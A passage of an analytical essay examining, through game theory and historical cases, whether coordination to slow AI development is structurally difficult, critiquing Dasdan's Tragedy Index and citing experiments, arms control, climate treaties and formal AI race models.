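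If an open race carried more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe, the leader would do better to wait than to answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to race would not be credible. Gan also considers a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Even perfect monitoring could not deter a breakout then, because the leader would rather leave it unanswered. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

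A larger common loss from mutual racing therefore makes the trigger strategy a stronger deterrent only as long as mutual racing remains better for a developer than holding back alone. Beyond that point the game becomes Chicken, and a developer that discovers a breach does best to keep holding back. Cooperation may then need no threat, if racing alone is dangerous enough to deter a developer from trying it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a lone racer creates as much risk as two firms racing together, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium when risk is high, but a strategy profile that supports restraint still is.

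A believable threat can still fail if the players talk after a breach. Permanent racing gives each developer 1 per round, and both would prefer to forgive and return to 3. A developer that expects this forgiveness has little to fear from breaking the agreement. Game theorists call this problem renegotiation. One solution is to make the punishment profitable for the injured party. After a breach, the offender holds back for one round while its rival races, and then both return to restraint. The offender gets 0 in that round and the rival gets 5, so the rival has no reason to waive the penalty. With certain detection, this deters a breach if δ is at least two thirds. The offender also prefers to accept the penalty, because refusing would only postpone the return to restraint. But a developer whose breakout has already won the race would have no reason to hold back while its rival caught up.

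Punishing may also hurt the punisher more than the offender. One remedy is to threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 in every round while the offender gets 0. Each refusal to punish then requires a longer punishment than the last, and for players who discount the future, the later rounds eventually count too little to deter anyone. Their solution for two players is a fixed period in which both limit each other's payoffs as much as they can, followed by a return to the agreement. Any departure restarts the period, so each player goes along with the punishment to get back to cooperation.

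With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin instead give those who carried out the punishment slightly higher payoffs afterwards. This works only if one player's payoff can rise or fall without everyone else's doing the same. The folk theorem fails in their example of a game where three players always receive identical payoffs, because nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the offender equally. AI developers facing a catastrophe that would strike all of them come closer to that case as the shared danger grows relative to what they could win from one another.

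## What separates a structural enforcement problem from a hard one?

If two developers have a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of a return to racing restrains both only if the chance of detecting a breach is at least 11%. If the chance is 5%, the threat fails, but it would work if inspectors raised the chance to 20% or if a court fined a proven defector 25 points on top of the renewed race. Whether the developers' failure is structural depends on whether inspectors and courts are among the available remedies.

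### Three levels of claim

Dasdan distinguishes three strengths of claim about a coordination failure:

1. Universal defection is an equilibrium, and everyone would prefer universal cooperation.
2. Universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, and everyone would prefer universal cooperation.
3. No arrangement in a stated class makes permanent universal cooperation self-enforcing, meaning that nobody would gain by breaking it.

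The assurance game supports only the first claim. In that game, an agreement to hold back needs no policing, because a developer that broke it would lose too. Torges draws the same contrast between coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, but adds that players who prefer different agreements may each hold out for their own. This bargaining can be slow and may fail, but the players don't need a new enforcer to end it.

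The prisoner's dilemma supports the second claim, which covers a single round without threats, inspectors or fines. A 3-point fine ended the original developers' dilemma, so the second claim doesn't show that remedies fail. Only the third claim shows that, so only the third should be called "structural", though Dasdan uses the word more broadly.

The strength of the third claim depends on which arrangements it covers. Every prisoner's dilemma is structural if the claim covers only unenforced promises, but hardly any is if it also covers a world government with inspectors in every building. Even a well-specified claim doesn't rule out partial restraint, such as taking turns.

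### What each obstacle changes

A party gains nothing from a secret breach if the temptation ratio τ is at most ψδ/(1 − δ), where ψ is the chance of detection. Dasdan's four obstacles to enforcement affect different parts of this condition.

Without an authority, nobody can fine a defector, so a developer that gets caught loses only the 2 points per round that the agreement was worth, as the condition already assumes.

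If the players cannot verify one another's conduct, ψ falls. At zero, no amount of patience deters a breach.

Cooperation is worth less if each developer has to pay for inspection in every round while the agreement lasts. A developer that cheats still gains 2 points, because it pays for that round's inspection either way, but it has less to lose if caught. The table shows how likely detection must be for the agreement to hold when δ is 0.9.

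| Cost of inspection per round | What the agreement is still worth | τ | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 44% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 10 | More than 100% |

In the last row, both developers would still be better off than in a race, but the gain would be too small to sustain the agreement even if cheating were certain to be detected. The cost of monitoring can therefore defeat an agreement even when it is less than coordination is worth. For weapons agreements, this expense is seldom the deciding factor. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers the budget for inspections typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war.

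Promises that are not credible can make the condition harder to meet in two ways. If a new government may abandon the agreement, its future benefits count for less, so δ falls. And if a developer thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will carry out the threat after an alarm, a 20% chance of detection deters no better than a 10% chance would if the threat were certain to be carried out, which is just below the 11% required.

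Each of these obstacles suggests a remedy, such as more inspectors, cheaper inspections or firmer commitments. If the players could improve one quantity without worsening another, enough effort would overcome most failures.

### When better inspection makes an agreement less safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would face the same response as if there had never been a deal, so neither side would lose anything by making one.

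Real inspectors see more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

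The developers' game can illustrate it. Suppose A inspects B, A's conduct is in plain view, and both have a δ of 0.9. B will not race in secret if the chance of detection is at least 11%. A, however, could use B's secrets in an open breach. It would gain 2 points plus the value of the secrets, then lose 2 points in every later round, a loss worth 18 points today. A therefore keeps the agreement only if the secrets are worth no more than 16 points. If each percentage point of detection exposes secrets worth 1 point, any level of inspection from 11% to 16% works. If it exposes secrets worth 2 points, A can be trusted only up to 8%, which is too low to deter B, so no level works. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because it would make B more likely to comply but give A more reason to break the agreement.

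Coe and Vaynman mainly model one state that may arm and another that monitors it, but they show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm. The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must look harder to find them. It is also worse where other secrets lie close to what inspectors need to see. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) relate these differences to how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy.

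Arms control is uncommon. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That count is generous, since it includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers. Meanwhile, the world spent $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman.

They find the trade-off in three very different settings. One is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so an inspection thorough enough to prove Iraq had disarmed would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign Iraq had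 weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, and limits on bombers would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

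The third setting, the Cold War, includes a case in which the trade-off eased. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The United States later proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The failure had been structural relative to the inspections first proposed, and more inspections of that kind would have made it worse.

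The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the racing the trade-off caused. Other factors may also help explain the 1987 treaty. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence, so inspections would have seemed less dangerous to them even without the new sensor. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in each country made the other less sure of its intentions, and that this doubt made a closely monitored agreement worth trying. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on governments' beliefs, which can be wrong.

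### Who would build the enforcer?

An authority that could fine defectors would remove the first obstacle, but someone would have to create and pay for it. Everyone would benefit, including those who contributed nothing, so Olson's argument about large groups applies to this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the free rider problem.

Suppose ten states could each contribute 2 points to an inspectorate, and each contribution produced 10 points of benefit, shared equally among them. A state would get back only 1 point from its own contribution, so each would do better by not contributing. All would then get 0, although each would gain 8 if they all contributed. Funding an inspectorate to solve one dilemma therefore creates another. Dasdan makes this point about global labour standards, which would require states to solve "a higher-order coordination problem" first.

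The same difficulty affects punishment without an authority. Price et al. (2002) point out that punishing a free rider usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, so each member of a group would rather leave it to the others. Punishing those who fail to punish requires sacrifice too, so the same problem recurs at each further level.

The threat to resume racing avoids this difficulty in the developers' game because nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. When that threat is too weak, players need fines, boycotts or inspectorates, which do require someone to make a sacrifice.

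Groups sometimes solve the problem anyway. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in sanctioning others can be surprisingly robust compared with the original task. Heckathorn argues that hypocrisy can help, because people may demand restraint from others that they do not practise themselves. The developers have a motive to do this, because each gains 3 or 4 points when its rival stops racing, whether or not it races itself.

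*How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society* (Mathew, 2017) examines the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment to make people take part in warfare against other groups. When asked about imaginary cases, the Turkana wanted to punish people who had failed to sanction others, as well as those who had sanctioned irresponsibly. These opinions show that the regress of punishing those who fail to punish can end. But they are about hypothetical cases and come from a society where informal punishment already works, so they are little help in explaining how rival states could create a costly new institution.

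The second-order problem also limits which remedies are available. A treaty with fines might hold once it existed, but it is not an available remedy if no government has reason to take the first step toward creating one.

### Is "structural" just another word for unsolved?

A critic could call the idea of a structural failure circular. Before deposit insurance, a bank run might have counted as a structural failure. Once the insurance worked, a defender of the label could say it had changed the structure. If every success is treated as a change of structure, no evidence can count against the claim that a failure is structural.

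Dasdan replies by listing observations that would count against the argument. If a firm earned more by restraining itself while its rivals expanded, that would show that the payoffs in the working-hours model are wrong. If major AI developers kept up a voluntary and verifiable pause for at least 12 months, that would show that cooperation can last without a change in incentives, information or institutions. A global cap on computing power that held without defections would show that enforcement is easier than Dasdan believes.

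The last of these may not settle the matter, because Dasdan would revise only the rating of the obstacles after such a success and keep the rest of the analysis. Critics can make their claim testable by naming in advance the class of agreement they think will fail. If they say that no cap with inspections can hold, one that does hold proves them wrong, but it wouldn't refute a claim about voluntary pledges alone.

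The quantities must also be estimated from evidence other than the outcome. Inferring from a treaty's failure that detection was difficult does not explain the failure. Coe and Vaynman largely avoid this mistake by drawing on what officials wrote at the time. In 1921, for instance, before the first naval treaty, the British Admiralty expected to learn fairly soon of any new battleship under construction.

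The charge of circularity still partly holds for AI. Dasdan assigns the highest grade of enforcement difficulty to cases where enforcement is "judged infeasible with existing means", and uses AI development as the example. Giving AI that grade therefore repeats that judgement without adding evidence for it.

### Can calling a race unstoppable make it so?

A second objection is that the label itself may be self-fulfilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes countries insecure. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* likewise calls the American rhetoric and lobbying a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that many in the United States already believe they are in a race with China, although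 China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The paper warns the United States against provoking the race it fears. None of these works measures how much the rhetoric adds to the competition that would exist without it.

A gloomy forecast would not change the outcome of a single prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best to race whatever it expects the other to do. In the assurance game, the forecast could decide the outcome. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer holds back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. If the forecast lowers its confidence from 60% to 40%, it races, and the forecast comes true. The same can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where permanent racing is always an equilibrium, even when the players could sustain restraint.

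Beliefs about the danger can also change which game the players are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that weigh the advantage of winning against the cost of losing control of superintelligence. If both think that cost is low, they race. If they think it is higher, each may pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. If they think it is high enough, both pause regardless of trust. In another case, the leading state pauses and the one behind it races. The model supports the objection in principle, but it does not show which of these cases we are in. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.

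The label can also distort what people ask of a remedy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that advocates of racing may implicitly assume a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that only extremely reliable verification would work. It argues that the race is an assurance game, in which imperfect verification can be enough, and that political will is a bigger barrier than technology. But even a prisoner's dilemma does not by itself require near-perfect verification. The patient developers at the start of this section needed only an 11% chance of detection, although they would need a much higher one if a single breakout could win the race for good.

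Keeping quiet about a structural failure would not help, since people would go on signing pledges that cannot hold. But the wording of the claim matters. Governments have a reason to work on inspections if they are told that no pledge will last without them, but a reason to join the race if they are told that nothing can stop it. Dasdan's paper claims only that coordination is structurally difficult, and explicitly does not call it impossible.

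## What do experiments and past cases show?

When defection is dominant and nobody can enforce an agreement, every player should defect in a single round. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more than this at first, but many end up defecting. Economists usually study this with a public goods game, in which each player divides money between themselves and a fund that benefits the whole group.

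### Contributing, punishing and talking

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with 112 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round. Every token given to the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, and if nobody gave, each kept 20. A student who kept everything while the other three gave everything got 44. The temptation ratio was 12/12, or 1, the same as in the developers' game.

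The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In the punishment version, they saw what each group member had given and could pay to cut that member's earnings for the round. A 10% cut cost the punisher 1 token and a 100% cut cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new one every round. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

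| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Purely selfish players would give nothing in any of these versions, because nobody would pay to punish and so nobody would fear punishment. Without punishment, the students came close to that by the last round, when 75% of those in changing groups and 53% of those in stable groups gave nothing. With punishment, 82.5% of the students in stable groups gave all 20 tokens in the last round, even though a punisher could no longer recover the cost of punishing.

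The decline without punishment is typical. In twelve earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter summarise, players gave 40% to 60% of their money in the first rounds, but 73% of them gave nothing in the last. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to a mix of selfish people and people who give as long as the rest of the group does. Punishment affects only the free rider, but without it a conditional giver can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the other givers. A few selfish players can therefore lower the whole group's contributions.

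So the students were more willing to pay for enforcement than the theory of second-order free riding predicts. But the stakes were only a few dollars, everyone could see who had held back, and the targets could not retaliate because they never learned who had punished them.

Punishment also uses up money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 7,100 people that varied 14 features of the game, such as group size, number of rounds and the price of punishing. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns when nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns when everybody does. In the second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and chance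 could explain the drop.

Results varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 under the most favourable conditions and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 under the least favourable. The best predictor of its effect was whether the players could communicate.

Talking by itself has a large effect, especially face to face. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that talking raised cooperation in a social dilemma by 56 percentage points. The paper attributes roughly 74% of this increase to people judging whether their partner was the cooperative type and acting on that judgement. Someone who cared only about money would not need that judgement, because defecting pays more whether or not the partner cooperates. Many participants must therefore have preferred to cooperate with a cooperator, which made the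 game an assurance game for them even though its monetary payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

Profits and losses alone may not be enough to identify the game in a real race, because players may value fairness or a clear conscience enough to change it. We can't infer from experiments on students playing for pocket money whether company boards and governments care that much about either.

### Simulated AI races

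In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

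Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players played about as unsafely with a 90% maximum risk as with a 60% one. Looking for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

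These patterns fit the idea that people race partly because others do. But they come from a search made after the original predictions failed, so they need a new test. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back to spare others.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, resembles the real contest more closely. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, typically from the United States and China. They choose policies and divide up their research effort, openly or in secret, as they work towards AI that could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

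In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first.

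In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many agreements the teams made or how many they kept, and the facilitators completed a written record for only 17 games. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. The rules gave each team its own conditions for victory, and the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The games show that informed people will break agreements under such incentives, but not that real developers face the same incentives.

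### Language models as players

Companies and governments now use AI systems in settings where the systems' choices may matter. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,535 short scenarios, each built on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Each model chose for both sides. The table shows how often the choices produced the best combined result in three of the six games.

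| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Assurance game | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |

In the assurance game, the models missed the better equilibrium in more than 40% of cases, even though defection is not a dominant strategy.

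The differences between the models also don't fit on a single scale from selfish to cooperative. Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the assurance game, roughly what one would expect of a self-interested player who trusts the other side. GPT-5.2 had the reverse pattern, scoring 59% and 31%.

The models' choices depended heavily on wording. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Telling six of the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of best combined results across all the games from 62% to 93%. But in Chicken, the share of crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Once a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on.

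These were single choices in imaginary situations, most of which another language model had written and screened. They show how models answer such questions, which may differ from how they act over weeks of real work.

### Villages, hockey players and banks

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries, whereas Hardin had expected herders to ruin a pasture they shared. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half the money.

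Ostrom found eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions.
3. A say for users in changing the rules.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. A government that lets the users organise.
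8. Several layers of organisation where the resource is large.

Several of these features make rule-breaking likely to be detected with little effort. On some Spanish canals, farmers take water in turn, and the next in line waits nearby for the previous farmer to finish. Each has a reason to watch, and watching takes almost no extra effort. People would still benefit from grazing an additional cow or taking an extra hour of water if nobody objected, so the temptation remains, but these communities have no serious difficulty with enforcement. Hardin later conceded that his original argument should have referred to an "unmanaged" commons.

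Ostrom also described commons that failed, including fisheries in Turkey where fishermen never agreed on effective rules. A village can count on a government that at least tolerates its fines, but states have no such authority above them.

The National Hockey League always had the authority to require helmets. In 1979 it made them compulsory for players who signed their first contracts from that summer, and let established players opt out. Detection was certain because everyone in the arena could see a bare head, and the league could keep an offender off the ice. Dasdan originally counted the helmet case as one of enforcement difficulty because there was no binding rule, but the lack of a rule is not an obstacle to making one. The league still took ten years after Green's injury to adopt a rule it could easily enforce.

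Bank runs needed a different remedy. Suppose two depositors each put 100 into a bank, which lends the money out. The loans will bring in 240 if the bank can wait, but only 120 if it has to sell them now. A depositor who withdraws early may claim up to 100.

| | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 120, 120 | 40, 100 |
| **A withdraws** | 100, 40 | 60, 60 |

If only A withdraws, the bank must sell five sixths of its loans to pay the 100, and B later gets 40 from the remaining sixth. If both withdraw, they share 120, or 60 each. Each depositor gets more by matching the other's choice (120 against 100 if the other stays, 60 against 40 if the other withdraws), so this is an assurance game, as is Diamond and Dybvig's model with many depositors.

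Now suppose the government guarantees each depositor 100. A depositor who stays while the other withdraws gets 100 instead of 40, so neither gains by running. If nobody runs, the guarantee costs the government nothing. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance removed the danger of being the one who stayed, which Dasdan first described, incorrectly, as removing dominance.

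Deposit insurance works only for the deposits it covers. More than 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank exceeded the insurance limit in 2023, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day before the bank failed. Insurance can also tempt banks to take bigger risks, so governments supervise the banks they insure.

### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

States have no authority above them to impose fixes like a helmet rule or deposit insurance, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental treaties could last without an enforcer. Such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In Barrett's models, members act as a bloc. They limit pollution as long as doing so benefits them jointly, and they stop if too many of them leave.

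The earlier model of shared harm can illustrate this. Suppose each of five countries can earn 3 points by defecting, and each defection does 10 points of damage, split equally among the five. Two is again the smallest coalition that gains by holding back, because each member's restraint saves the pair 4 points. Neither member leaves, since the other would then defect too. In a coalition of three, however, any one member could leave and the other two would still hold back, so a treaty of three falls apart.

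| Earned by defecting | Gain to each country if all five hold back | Members of a lasting treaty | Gain to each member from that treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

All five countries join the treaty only when there is little to gain from it. Barrett finds that where cooperation would do the most good, a self-enforcing treaty tends to have few members or require little of them.

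The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. One reason is that defection was not the dominant strategy for the United States, the largest economy. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country by more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone, at a cost of about $21 billion.

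For other countries, the treaty changed the payoffs. Members agreed to stop trading in the banned chemicals with outsiders. In the first row of the table, a country that defects earns 3 points and bears 2 points of the damage it causes, for a net gain of 1. Suppose an outsider also loses half a point of trade for every member. It still gains by defecting when there is one member, but with four it loses 2 points of trade and does better to join. Joining becomes more attractive as others join, as in an assurance game. The treaty took effect only after ratification by states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, to reassure countries that feared going first. From 1990, richer members also paid the costs of poorer ones.

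The Montreal Protocol survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty withstood the years it took to detect the breach because other countries could undo any lead the violators gained.

Agreements on greenhouse gases have had no comparable trade penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada missed its target and withdrew without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has left it twice. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2015.

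The clearest change has been in the payoffs. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, so in many places a new solar plant is now cheaper than a new coal plant. In those places, a country benefits from restraint whatever other countries do. Enforcement is as weak as before, and many other sources of emissions have no equally cheap substitute.

### Nuclear weapons and the security dilemma

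Jervis used the term "security dilemma" for cases where the weapons one state buys for its own safety make others less safe. Dasdan treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but Jervis also used the Stag Hunt and asked what would make cooperation more likely. He answered that it depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. If attack is easier and all weapons look alike, even a peaceful state has reason to arm early.

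Nuclear weapons changed the first of these conditions. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate after almost any attack, so its rival gains little from building more warheads. Satellites improved detection, so when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, each could count the other's launch sites from space without sending inspectors who might learn too much.

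The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. Treaties explain only part of the decline, because much of it came after the Cold War had ended and the rivalry had eased. The agreements have also proved easy to leave. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

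### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan tries to place such cases on a single scale. The Tragedy Index grades each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root. AI gets "high" for its number of players and its externalities, and "extreme" for dominance, Pareto-inefficiency and enforcement difficulty:

(1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000)^(1/5) = (10^18)^(1/5) = 10^3.6 ≈ 3,981

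In the revised paper, climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000, the same as a case with five "high" grades. AI's score is about four times as large, but it would also be 1,000 if Dasdan lowered AI's grades on three of the five conditions by one step each.

The size of the gap also depends on Dasdan's choice to make each grade worth ten times the one below it, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". If each grade were worth twice the one below, AI would score only about 1.5 times as much as the others. The first version of the paper claimed that AI faced "orders-of-magnitude greater" difficulty than climate change, but its scores, 3,981 for AI and 631 for climate change, differed by less than one order of magnitude.

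All the grades are one author's judgements, and small revisions change the scores a lot. The score for climate change rose from 631 to 1,000 between the two versions, the same increase as raising one condition by one grade. Raising the grade for the common loss from "high" to "extreme" multiplies the score by about 1.6, even though a larger loss can make cooperation easier to sustain, as it did in the developers' game.

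Bank runs expose the most serious weakness in the scoring. The first version multiplied the conditions together and counted an absent one as zero, which made the whole score zero. Since withdrawing is not dominant, a strict grader would give bank runs 0. Dasdan gives them 1,000, the same as climate change. Yet deposit insurance largely stopped runs by ordinary depositors within about a year, while three decades of climate treaties have not stopped emissions from rising.

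## Does racing pay an AI developer whatever its rivals do?

Dasdan gives AI development the highest grade for dominance, based on two cases. If its rivals hold back, a developer that races may reach advanced AI first and capture the entire market. If its rivals race, a developer that holds back may lose its place in the market for good. Racing therefore seems better in either case. But this argument covers only a developer's gains over its rivals, not the disaster it might bring on itself. Including that danger could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Results differ across formal models of the AI race largely because the danger is modeled differently.

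### Trading safety for speed

The first of these models was *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing.

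Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/(n × e), or full safety if that is more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

A team benefits from extra safety only if it wins. A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Greater enmity makes a team more eager to keep its rivals from winning.

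Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that knowledge tends to increase the danger. If two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own capability, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. If they learn each other's capability as well, the average stays at 67%, but the risk now depends on how close the race is. A team that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of up to 0.8 without falling behind, while a team that is 0.1 ahead can go only up to 0.1.

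Whether cutting corners is dominant in this model depends on the size of the cut. In the table below, two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. Each can either keep full safety or make one particular cut. The entries show a team's chance of winning safely.

| | Cut to 80% safety | Cut to 50% safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team cuts | 50% | 50% |
| The team cuts alone | 54% | 44% |
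| The team keeps full safety alone | 32% | 13% |
| Both teams cut | 40% | 25% |

With the small cut, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the large one, it is an assurance game, because a team that halved its safety while its rival did not would lose more from the added risk of disaster than it gained from speed. But if the teams can choose any level, they do not stay at full safety. Once both are at 80%, each gains from a further small cut, and they keep cutting until they reach 50%. A race can therefore consist of many small prisoner's dilemmas even if no team would gain by halving its safety all at once.

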